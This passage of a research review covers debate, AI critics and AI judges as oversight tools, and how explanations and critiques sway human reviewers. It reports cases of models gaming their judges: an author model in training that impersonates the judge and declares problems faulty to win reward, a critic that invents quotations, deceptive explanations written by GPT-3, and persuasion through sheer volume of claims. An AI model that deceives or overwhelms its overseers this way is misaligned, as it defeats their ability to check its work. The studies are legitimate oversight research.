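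Another part of the study supports the finding from a fairer starting point. People who read a debate before discussing it in small groups improved from 52.0% to 63.0% accuracy, but the change was not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.118). The discussion added nothing, but when Carro and colleagues instead combined people's answers by a vote that gave confident people more weight, the groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

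Carro and colleagues also claim that the benefit carries over to related questions. Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same technology. Their accuracy went from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the corrected p-value was 1.0, so this is no evidence of a benefit. The researchers point out that these participants ended up about as accurate as those who answered the question they had read about. But the groups were small, and the margin of error on that comparison runs from 13 points worse to 15 points better, so finding no difference does not show that the two groups were equally accurate.

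People's confidence after a debate was more informative. Among everyone who judged a debate on the question they had read about, alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% were right, compared with 74.0% of those who rated their confidence at least 75 out of 100. An overseer could act on the confident verdicts and send the rest for another check.

The same debates did less for AI judges:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
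|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.93% | 95.96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.84% | 91.33% |
| GPT-4o | 86.36% | 84.85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.26% | 78.95% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.85% | 90.40% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were statistically significant. The larger models had probably learned most of these facts in training, so a debate could add little to what they knew and could still mislead them. Carro and colleagues also ran the test with instructions that gave each model a general belief about the technology, false in half the cases. This lowered the models' accuracy to about 50%. Debate then raised it by 7 points for GPT-4o and 10 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 4. The instructions told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change their minds if they met strong reasons, so a model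 that kept its answer may only have been following the first instruction.

When several copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discussed a debate as a panel, judges tended to join the majority whether or not it was right. In panels of three, a lone judge with the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, and a lone judge with the wrong answer gave it up 17.7% of the time. In panels made up of different models, lone judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time. Adding a different model to a panel therefore seems better than adding another copy of the same one.

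### When a critic helps a weaker model

Carro and colleagues assigned each debater a statement to defend, but Elasky and colleagues let the participants choose their positions. One model, the author, solved a problem and argued for its solution. A second copy of the same model, the critic, said whether it agreed and gave reasons. A weaker model saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and decided whether the solution was correct. The consultancy version had no critic. The problems came from competitive programming and from ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles, so the researchers could check every verdict.

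They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising wrong solutions and recognising right ones. For wrong solutions,

F1 = 2 × wrong solutions rejected / (all solutions rejected + all wrong solutions)

In the table of 100 pieces of work above, a judge who followed the critic would score 2 × 14 / (22 + 20) = 0.67 on the flawed pieces and 2 × 72 / (78 + 80) = 0.91 on the sound ones. Macro-F1 is the average of these two scores, 0.79. A judge who accepted all 100 pieces would be right 80% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.44, because they would reject none of the flawed pieces.

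The next table shows by how many percentage points debate improved macro-F1 over consultancy, and how often the judge did its own checking when its verdict was correct.

| Author and critic | Judge | Problems | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
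| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

Debate helped in three of the five pairings. In those three, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less once it had a critic to read. Five pairings are too few to tell whether the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or the models' general ability made the difference. The gain for the larger Qwen pairing fell to 7.3 points when the researchers gave the judge simpler instructions, because the judge then did better under consultancy.

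A judge that knows less can reach the wrong verdict even when the critic gives it a true, specific and easily checked criticism. In one case, a program gave the right answer for every input from 1 upwards but the wrong one for 0, and the critic said so. The judge drew up a table of checks that listed a special rule for 0, which the program did not have, and rejected the objection with high confidence.

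Where debate helped, it mostly did so by reducing how often judges accepted wrong solutions, which fell by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The rate at which they rejected right solutions stayed about the same. This is useful for training because a model rewarded for bad work learns to produce more of it.

The critics endorsed wrong solutions more often than they invented faults, especially in the logic puzzles. McAleese and colleagues are known for reporting the second kind of mistake. Perhaps the critic, as a copy of the author, found the same mistakes convincing. A judge should therefore be wary of treating a critic's approval as a second opinion, because the critic may approve the flawed work she most needs to hear about.

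Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. In the three successful pairings, removing the later rebuttals left 94% to 99% of verdicts unchanged. In the coding tests, a second consultant arguing for its own solution did not produce the same benefit, so the improvement did not come just from using more computation. For a single decision, it seems enough to get one critique from a model that evaluates the work better than the judge does, and then to check it.

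### Training by debate

A model trained on a judge's verdicts can learn to please the judge without doing better work, as happened with Ye and Benton's cheap grader. Researchers call this reward hacking. Arnesen and colleagues had shown in 2024 that training models to win debates could make judges more accurate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, asked whether a critic could protect the judge throughout a long training run. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the scores.)

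The researchers trained a Gemini model on competition mathematics, with a smaller Gemini model as judge. The judge read each solution and voted eight times on whether the final answer was right. The author's reward was the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward was the remaining share. If six of the eight votes favoured the author, it received 0.75 and the critic received 0.25. One model learned both roles, while the judge stayed the same. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

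Without a critic, the author soon learned to deceive the judge, and its reward kept rising as its accuracy fell. It wrote in an authoritative tone, declared problems faulty, and inserted remarks that impersonated the judge or a critic. These impersonations appeared about 90% of the time when training was 30% complete, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

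With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer, and the author's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. Debate therefore achieved 45% of the improvement that came from training on the correct answers. The difference in peaks is small. It probably matters more that accuracy did not collapse afterwards, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

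Training did not make the critic honest. It was told to confirm correct solutions, and at first it often did, but it was rewarded only for getting solutions rejected, and by late in training it rarely conceded that one was correct. Some of its objections identified steps that the author had skipped, and others were quibbles about the wording of the problem. In early trials with no word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won nearly every time, because the judge favoured longer ones. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this, but they also leave a critic little room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless developers restrict the debaters in some way.

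The researchers then weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic now invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the author had misread the problem, and it often persuaded the judge. Letting the author reply made the verdicts more reliable and the author more accurate. Rebuttals may have mattered here, but not for Elasky and colleagues, because this critic had learned to bluff in training and theirs had not.

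In 2026, Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment on easier mathematics problems. Kenton and colleagues report that the author became more accurate even though the critic learned to win with spurious objections, presumably because a correct answer is still the author's best chance with an unfair judge. A developer who only wants a better author might tolerate this, but someone who plans to rely on the critic's objections can't.

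It isn't clear how much training the critic needs. In Kenton and colleagues' early trials, debate with an untrained critic did no better than training without one. Gould and colleagues, whose 2026 work Kenton and colleagues cite, found that critics improved accuracy but that optimising the critic added little. Rewarding a critic for correct revisions, as Xi and colleagues did, reduces its incentive to bluff but requires problems with known answers.

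In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues also used the correct answers to train a critic. It learned to distinguish right solutions from wrong ones accurately, but improved only slowly when it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the truth. Saunders and colleagues had found that models may detect flaws they don't put into words. Here the obstacle may instead have been the judge, which Kenton and colleagues suspect was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

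Mathematics is also an awkward test of criticism, because a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. In trial debates on problems graded by the final answer, Elasky and colleagues found that models often did this, even on recent problems they were unlikely to have seen. A critic that correctly points out a nonsensical step in such a solution will mislead a judge who has to rule only on the answer.

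### Work with no answer key

Research papers, plans and designs have no final answer to mark as right or wrong. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave the central question of each of two unpublished papers to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model access, and further credit for running experiments. One of each original paper's authors then reviewed the agent's version as if for a leading conference.

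The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done almost all of the engineering unaided, including hundreds of experiments, but had drawn broad conclusions from tests on small or artificial datasets. One agent had tried a few ways of using a model's internal workings to detect a change in data, found that they failed, and concluded that no such method would work. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in much the same ways.

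Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer, which saw only the finished document, and to three outside reviewing tools. The separate reviewer never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and it raised many of the faults that the human experts raised later. For example, both the expert and the AI reviewer objected that the agent had hand-picked the personality traits it studied. But the AI reviews listed the most damaging faults among many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats and narrowed their claims when they needed to redesign their studies. They also relied too much on the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts.

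These results don't show that the AI reviewer was a good judge of research. Both papers were bad, and Kirgis and colleagues point out that a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. To count false alarms, they would need to give the same reviewer some good papers as well.

They would also need a way to decide which papers are good. The original authors knew their questions best, but they also knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Ordinary peer review is not a reliable standard either. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, the conference to which both original papers had been submitted, had two committees review the same papers. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second run of the process.

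## How explanations and critiques sway the people who read them

Suppose the engineer finds the payments agent's reports clear and helpful, and approves most of its changes. The reports may be helping her recognise good changes, or they may just make her approve more changes, good or bad. To find out, we need to separate three outcomes that studies often merge: whether readers like an explanation, whether they rely on the system that gave it, and whether they rely on that system only when it is right.

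*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) describes an imaginary traveller, David, who asks an AI travel assistant why it recommended a destination. It replies that he had mentioned a child and a love of the outdoors. David is satisfied and asks nothing more, but he can't tell whether the explanation is faithful. A survey would record his satisfaction and trust, but not whether that trust is warranted. Similarly, explanations raised the confidence of Hong and Roth's participants far more than their accuracy.

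Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong. In this invented example, the engineer receives 100 proposed changes, 80 right and 20 wrong. The first figure in each cell is for changes without explanations, and the second is for the same changes with them.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| **Right changes (80)** | 60 → 72 | 20 → 8 |
| **Wrong changes (20)** | 10 → 15 | 10 → 5 |

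Suppose a reviewer checks 100 changes, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. Without explanations, she accepts 75% of the right changes and 50% of the wrong ones, so she makes 70 correct decisions. With explanations, she accepts 90% of the right changes and 75% of the wrong ones, so she makes 77, still fewer than the 80 she would make by approving everything unread. Her overreliance has grown, because she accepts more wrong changes. She has also become worse at telling right changes from wrong ones, as the gap between her two acceptance rates has shrunk from 25 percentage points to 15. Researchers who measured only accuracy would miss both effects and call the explanations a success.

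The gain also depends on how often the agent is right. At the same acceptance rates, explanations help only when more than five in eight of its changes are right. If only half were right, she would make 5 fewer correct decisions in every 100 with explanations than without them. Accepting a bad change may also stop the payments, which is worse than the day that may be wasted by rejecting a good one.

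### The cost of checking

Bansal and colleagues found in *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021) that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong, which is much the same pattern as in the table. Vasconcelos and colleagues found in 2023 that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make the advice easier to check. Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve people's decisions mainly by helping them verify the advice.

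The payments engineer can quickly look up whether another program held the lock, but she would have to rerun the job to find out whether the timeout was too short. If checking takes an hour and the agent is usually right, she may reasonably skip the check, and she will then accept some wrong changes. Telling her to be more careful won't help much unless checking becomes easier.

### Explanations for false verdicts

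An explanation can also make a false claim harder to dismiss. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, showed 1,192 people 20 statements each, either news headlines or trivia. Participants rated each statement from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI system's verdict, and could then change their rating. About half the verdicts were deceptive. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw a reason that GPT-3, now a very old model, had been told to write.

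In one study, a deceptive verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and adding a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, the verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and the explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

The title makes a bolder claim, that deceptive explanations convince people more than honest ones do. Ratings moved further after deceptive explanations, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. But the researchers had not registered this comparison in advance, and the rating scale could account for some of the difference. Someone who rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only 1 point after an honest explanation, but can lower it by 3 after a deceptive one.

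One of the published examples also casts some doubt on the labels. Danry and colleagues label "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are bright orange. This example is a trivia item, though, and the figures above are for headlines.

People who did better on a test of careful thinking were not detectably harder to mislead with deceptive explanations. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading one.

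Deceptive explanations for false headlines were less convincing when the stated reason, even if true, would not have established the verdict. For true headlines, this flaw had no clear effect. A judge who knows little about the subject can therefore make a quick first check by asking whether a reason would settle the question, before finding out whether it is true. For example, "Jobs often time out on busy nights" would not show that this job needs a longer timeout, even if it were true.

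### Persuasion by the number of claims

An AI system can persuade people without trying to deceive them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several current models with human experts in four experiments, covering 18,978 written conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person, and then rated their agreement again. The discussions typically lasted about 14 minutes. A control group chatted about something unrelated.

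The human experts included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points relative to the control group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Forty-three of the debaters then spent eight hours studying their old conversations and practising against the AI that had beaten them, but they still shifted opinion by 4.1 points less than the AI did.

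The advantage seems to come from how much the AI systems wrote. They replied almost instantly with about 294 words, while the debaters took around 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited an AI system to human speed and length, its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable factual claims per conversation, down from about 37 to 12.

Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, so accuracy apparently added nothing. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. A persuader's share of inaccurate claims had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the persuader had lied or made things up.

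The slowed-down system differed in speed, length and number of claims at once, so the experiment doesn't establish which mattered most. Hackenburg and colleagues also can't say why more claims persuade more. Each claim may add a little, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that moves a particular reader. Some readers may take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with an unrelated chat, a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average gift by 21 pence, and one with a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence. When the researchers contacted people from the first three experiments again 5 to 10 months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but someone who has to approve a change the same afternoon would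 decide before the effect had faded.

The engineer may well be harder to sway than these participants, because she can check logs, while opinions about policy and gifts to charity have no correct answer. But the apparent mechanism would easily apply to her too. A critic that raises 37 points gives her more than she can check, and the false ones may affect her as much as the true ones. Kenton and colleagues' AI judge had the same weakness, which is why they had to limit the length of critiques.

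### Reviewing with an AI critic's findings on screen

A critique also affects what its reader notices. *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (Agarwaal, Perla and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that generates 15-second video advertisements from online product pages. The videos often misrepresent the product, for example by giving trousers an extra pocket or garbling a label. AI critics flag possible faults scene by scene. A human reviewer accepts or rejects each finding and adds any the critics missed.

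Reviewers who could see the findings marked the product as wrong in 58% of the 280 scenes in 60 advertisements. Two reviewers who later watched the same advertisements with the findings hidden marked it as wrong in 26%.

These figures are not directly comparable. The 58% counts scenes that more than half of an advertisement's reviewers marked (some advertisements had only one reviewer), whereas the 26% is the average for two individuals, who marked 33% and 19%. The form with findings also puts pressure on reviewers that a blank form does not, because they must accept or reject every finding before submitting, and accepting one automatically enters it in their answers.

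One reviewer did both versions, marking 57% of scenes when working with the findings and 19% when working without them two weeks later. Differences between people can't explain this drop, but boredom may explain some of it. Over the second pass, the median time per advertisement fell from 4.4 minutes for the first 20 to 1.5 for the last 20, and the share of scenes marked fell from 25% to 12%. But even in the first 20, the reviewer marked only 25% of scenes without the findings, compared with 61% of the same scenes with them.

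The findings clearly changed what people marked, but it is unknown whether they made the marks more accurate, because nobody established which of the 280 scenes really had faults. The marks of the two reviewers who worked without findings are not a reliable standard, since the two agreed with each other little better than chance. The product critic flags too much. On another 120 scenes, which people had labelled without seeing its output, only 26 of its 56 flags were right, yet reviewers in the main study accepted 75% of its product findings. The 26 correct flags did cover all but three of the faulty scenes.

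The same 120 scenes can support either figure, depending on what we assume. The critic flagged 68% of the 280 scenes. Suppose that, as before, 46% of its flags were right and it caught 90% of the faulty scenes. The share of faulty scenes would then be

0.68 × 0.46 / 0.90 = 35%

which is closer to what reviewers marked without the findings. But suppose instead that the critic flagged sound scenes as often as before, which was 33% of the time. If d is the share of faulty scenes, then

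0.90 × d + 0.33 × (1 − d) = 0.68

and d is about 61%, close to what reviewers marked with the findings on screen. The second assumption seems more natural, since a critic's flags are right more often when there are more faults to find. It fails if these advertisements were harder to judge and so produced more false alarms.

Reviewers rejected 153 of the 187 findings about mispronounced words, which anyone can check by listening. They accepted 90% of the findings about garbled text on the product, but only 61% of those about its shape, colour, logo or markings. The text findings may have been right more often. To distinguish good judgment from deference, researchers could plant known faults in advertisements that had none and vary which advertisements reviewers see with the findings on screen.

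### One critique and four similar ratings

People who read the same critique may also agree with each other more than they otherwise would. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) took as their example a paper that ICLR had rejected in 2025, after its original reviewers rated it 3, 6, 6 and 8. ChatGPT 5.1 wrote a detailed critique of the paper without a score. Four newly recruited people read the critique and rated the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. On ICLR's scale, 5 is just below the acceptance threshold and 6 is just above it.

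The average rating fell only slightly, from 5.75 to 5.25, but the gap between the highest and lowest ratings shrank from five points to one. Wang and colleagues suggest that the critique may have anchored the ratings, giving all four people the same starting point, which they stayed near. A long list of strengths and weaknesses with no verdict makes a middling score the obvious choice.

With one paper and four people, chance could easily produce this result. The two groups also had different members, and the original ratings came after the paper's authors had replied to their reviewers. Two of the four new people never opened the paper, so they were rating ChatGPT's description of it.

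These scores could mislead a conference chair whether or not anchoring explains them. A chair who sees 5, 5, 5 and 6 will probably assume that four people reached the same view independently. If the critique missed the paper's worst flaw, all four may have missed it too. In this case the chair rejected the paper, as ICLR had.

### Ways to protect the reader's judgment

There is little evidence that people are less swayed by a critique if they record their own judgment before reading it. In a study by Danry and colleagues, participants rated every statement before they saw the AI system's verdict, and deceptive explanations still swayed them. The study had no comparison group that saw the verdict first, so we can't tell whether the early rating helped a little.

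Judging first also shows how far the critique moved a reader, since her first and final judgments can be compared, and she may notice faults that the critic missed. In the advertisement study, one of the reviewers who worked without findings had never seen the advertisements before. The product critic had passed about a quarter of the scenes this person marked, though some of these marks may have been mistakes. Judging first requires a second review of everything, which typically takes 2.9 minutes per advertisement, so a company might do it only for a random sample.

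There is more support for tying each claim to evidence that the reader can check easily. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations reduce overreliance under this condition, and the advertisement reviewers' handling of the pronunciation findings fits that result. The product critic cites the moment in the video, the place on the screen and the catalogue photo to compare. Checkable claims can still mislead if a critic picks only the log entries that support its case.

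The number of claims also matters, if Hackenburg and colleagues are right about why AI systems persuade. Limiting a critic to its three most serious objections leaves the judge time to check them all, and might also have helped the research agents that Kirgis and colleagues studied, which gave fatal and trivial objections similar weight. But a critic that raises fewer objections also misses more faults. With a stricter threshold, 15 of the product critic's 21 flags would have been right, but it would have caught only 15 of the 29 faulty scenes instead of 26. Agarwaal and colleagues chose to accept the false alarms because a reviewer can reject one with a click, while a missed fault may reach customers.

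Wang and colleagues' main proposal is to separate criticising from deciding. Whoever writes a critique should not also turn it into a score or recommendation that counts towards the decision. Before the decision, someone else checks whether the objection is supported by evidence, is based on a correct reading of the work, and is serious enough to affect the outcome. The decision-maker can then give less weight to objections that fail these checks.

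In their trial, ChatGPT also read each original reviewer's comments without the score and estimated what rating they supported. It estimated a 6 from the comments of the reviewer who had given the paper a 3, and flagged those comments as superficial, inaccurate and misguided. The gap gives the chair a reason to check that review, though it doesn't prove the 3 was wrong. When ChatGPT assessed its own critique, it found no faults and gave the paper an 8, while the four people who read the same critique gave it 5 or 6. This is only one case, but it fits Sumner's reason for keeping authors and critics separate.

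All four people who worked from ChatGPT's critique found this easier than writing an ordinary review. Wang and colleagues calculate that replacing some full reviews with such checks would save reviewers time if a check takes less work than a review. But if it takes less work because people don't open the paper, it also provides less oversight.

A form's design can also undo the separation. In the advertisement system, a person formally decides, but accepting a finding copies the critic's category of fault into the reviewer's answer, and reviewers kept that category 91% of the time. A rule then rejects any advertisement with at least one scene in which the product is wrong, unless a person overrules it. Across the full study, this rule alone would have rejected 117 of 120 advertisements. Asking reviewers to write their own answer after reading a finding would give them more control over the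 decision, but Agarwaal and colleagues did not test this.

A further remedy is to give people better tools for criticising the explanations themselves. Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026), in *ExCritique*, built one for people who have thousands of explanations to check. The explanations come from a model that answers multiple-choice questions about pictures, and the tool displays three automatic scores for each:

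- Visual fidelity is the share of the explanation's claims about the picture that a second model confirms.
- Contrastiveness is how strongly the explanation supports the model's answer compared with the other options.
- Concept attribution is the share of the relevant things in the picture that the explanation mentions.

A user can pick out suspicious combinations, such as explanations that make a strong case for an answer but include claims the picture doesn't support. She can then open each case to see how the tool calculated its scores. She needs to check because a high score doesn't mean the answer is right. Contrastiveness, for example, measures how strong a case the explanation makes for the model's answer, even if the answer is wrong. One explanation got the maximum contrastiveness score although the model had wrongly answered that two solutions had the same concentration of particles.

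Sixteen people, mostly doctoral students, spent ten minutes with ExCritique and ten with a spreadsheet-style display of the same information. They identified an average of 2.44 possible problems when using ExCritique and 1.69 when using the spreadsheet. The difference is only just statistically significant, and the researchers didn't check whether the problems were real, so the additional ones may include false alarms.

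Several participants criticised the scores as well as the explanations, which they could do because the tool showed its working. The scores are AI findings too, and a bad one could mislead readers in the same way as a bad explanation. Hossain and colleagues cite earlier work in which showing people such scores changed how they judged a model's answers.
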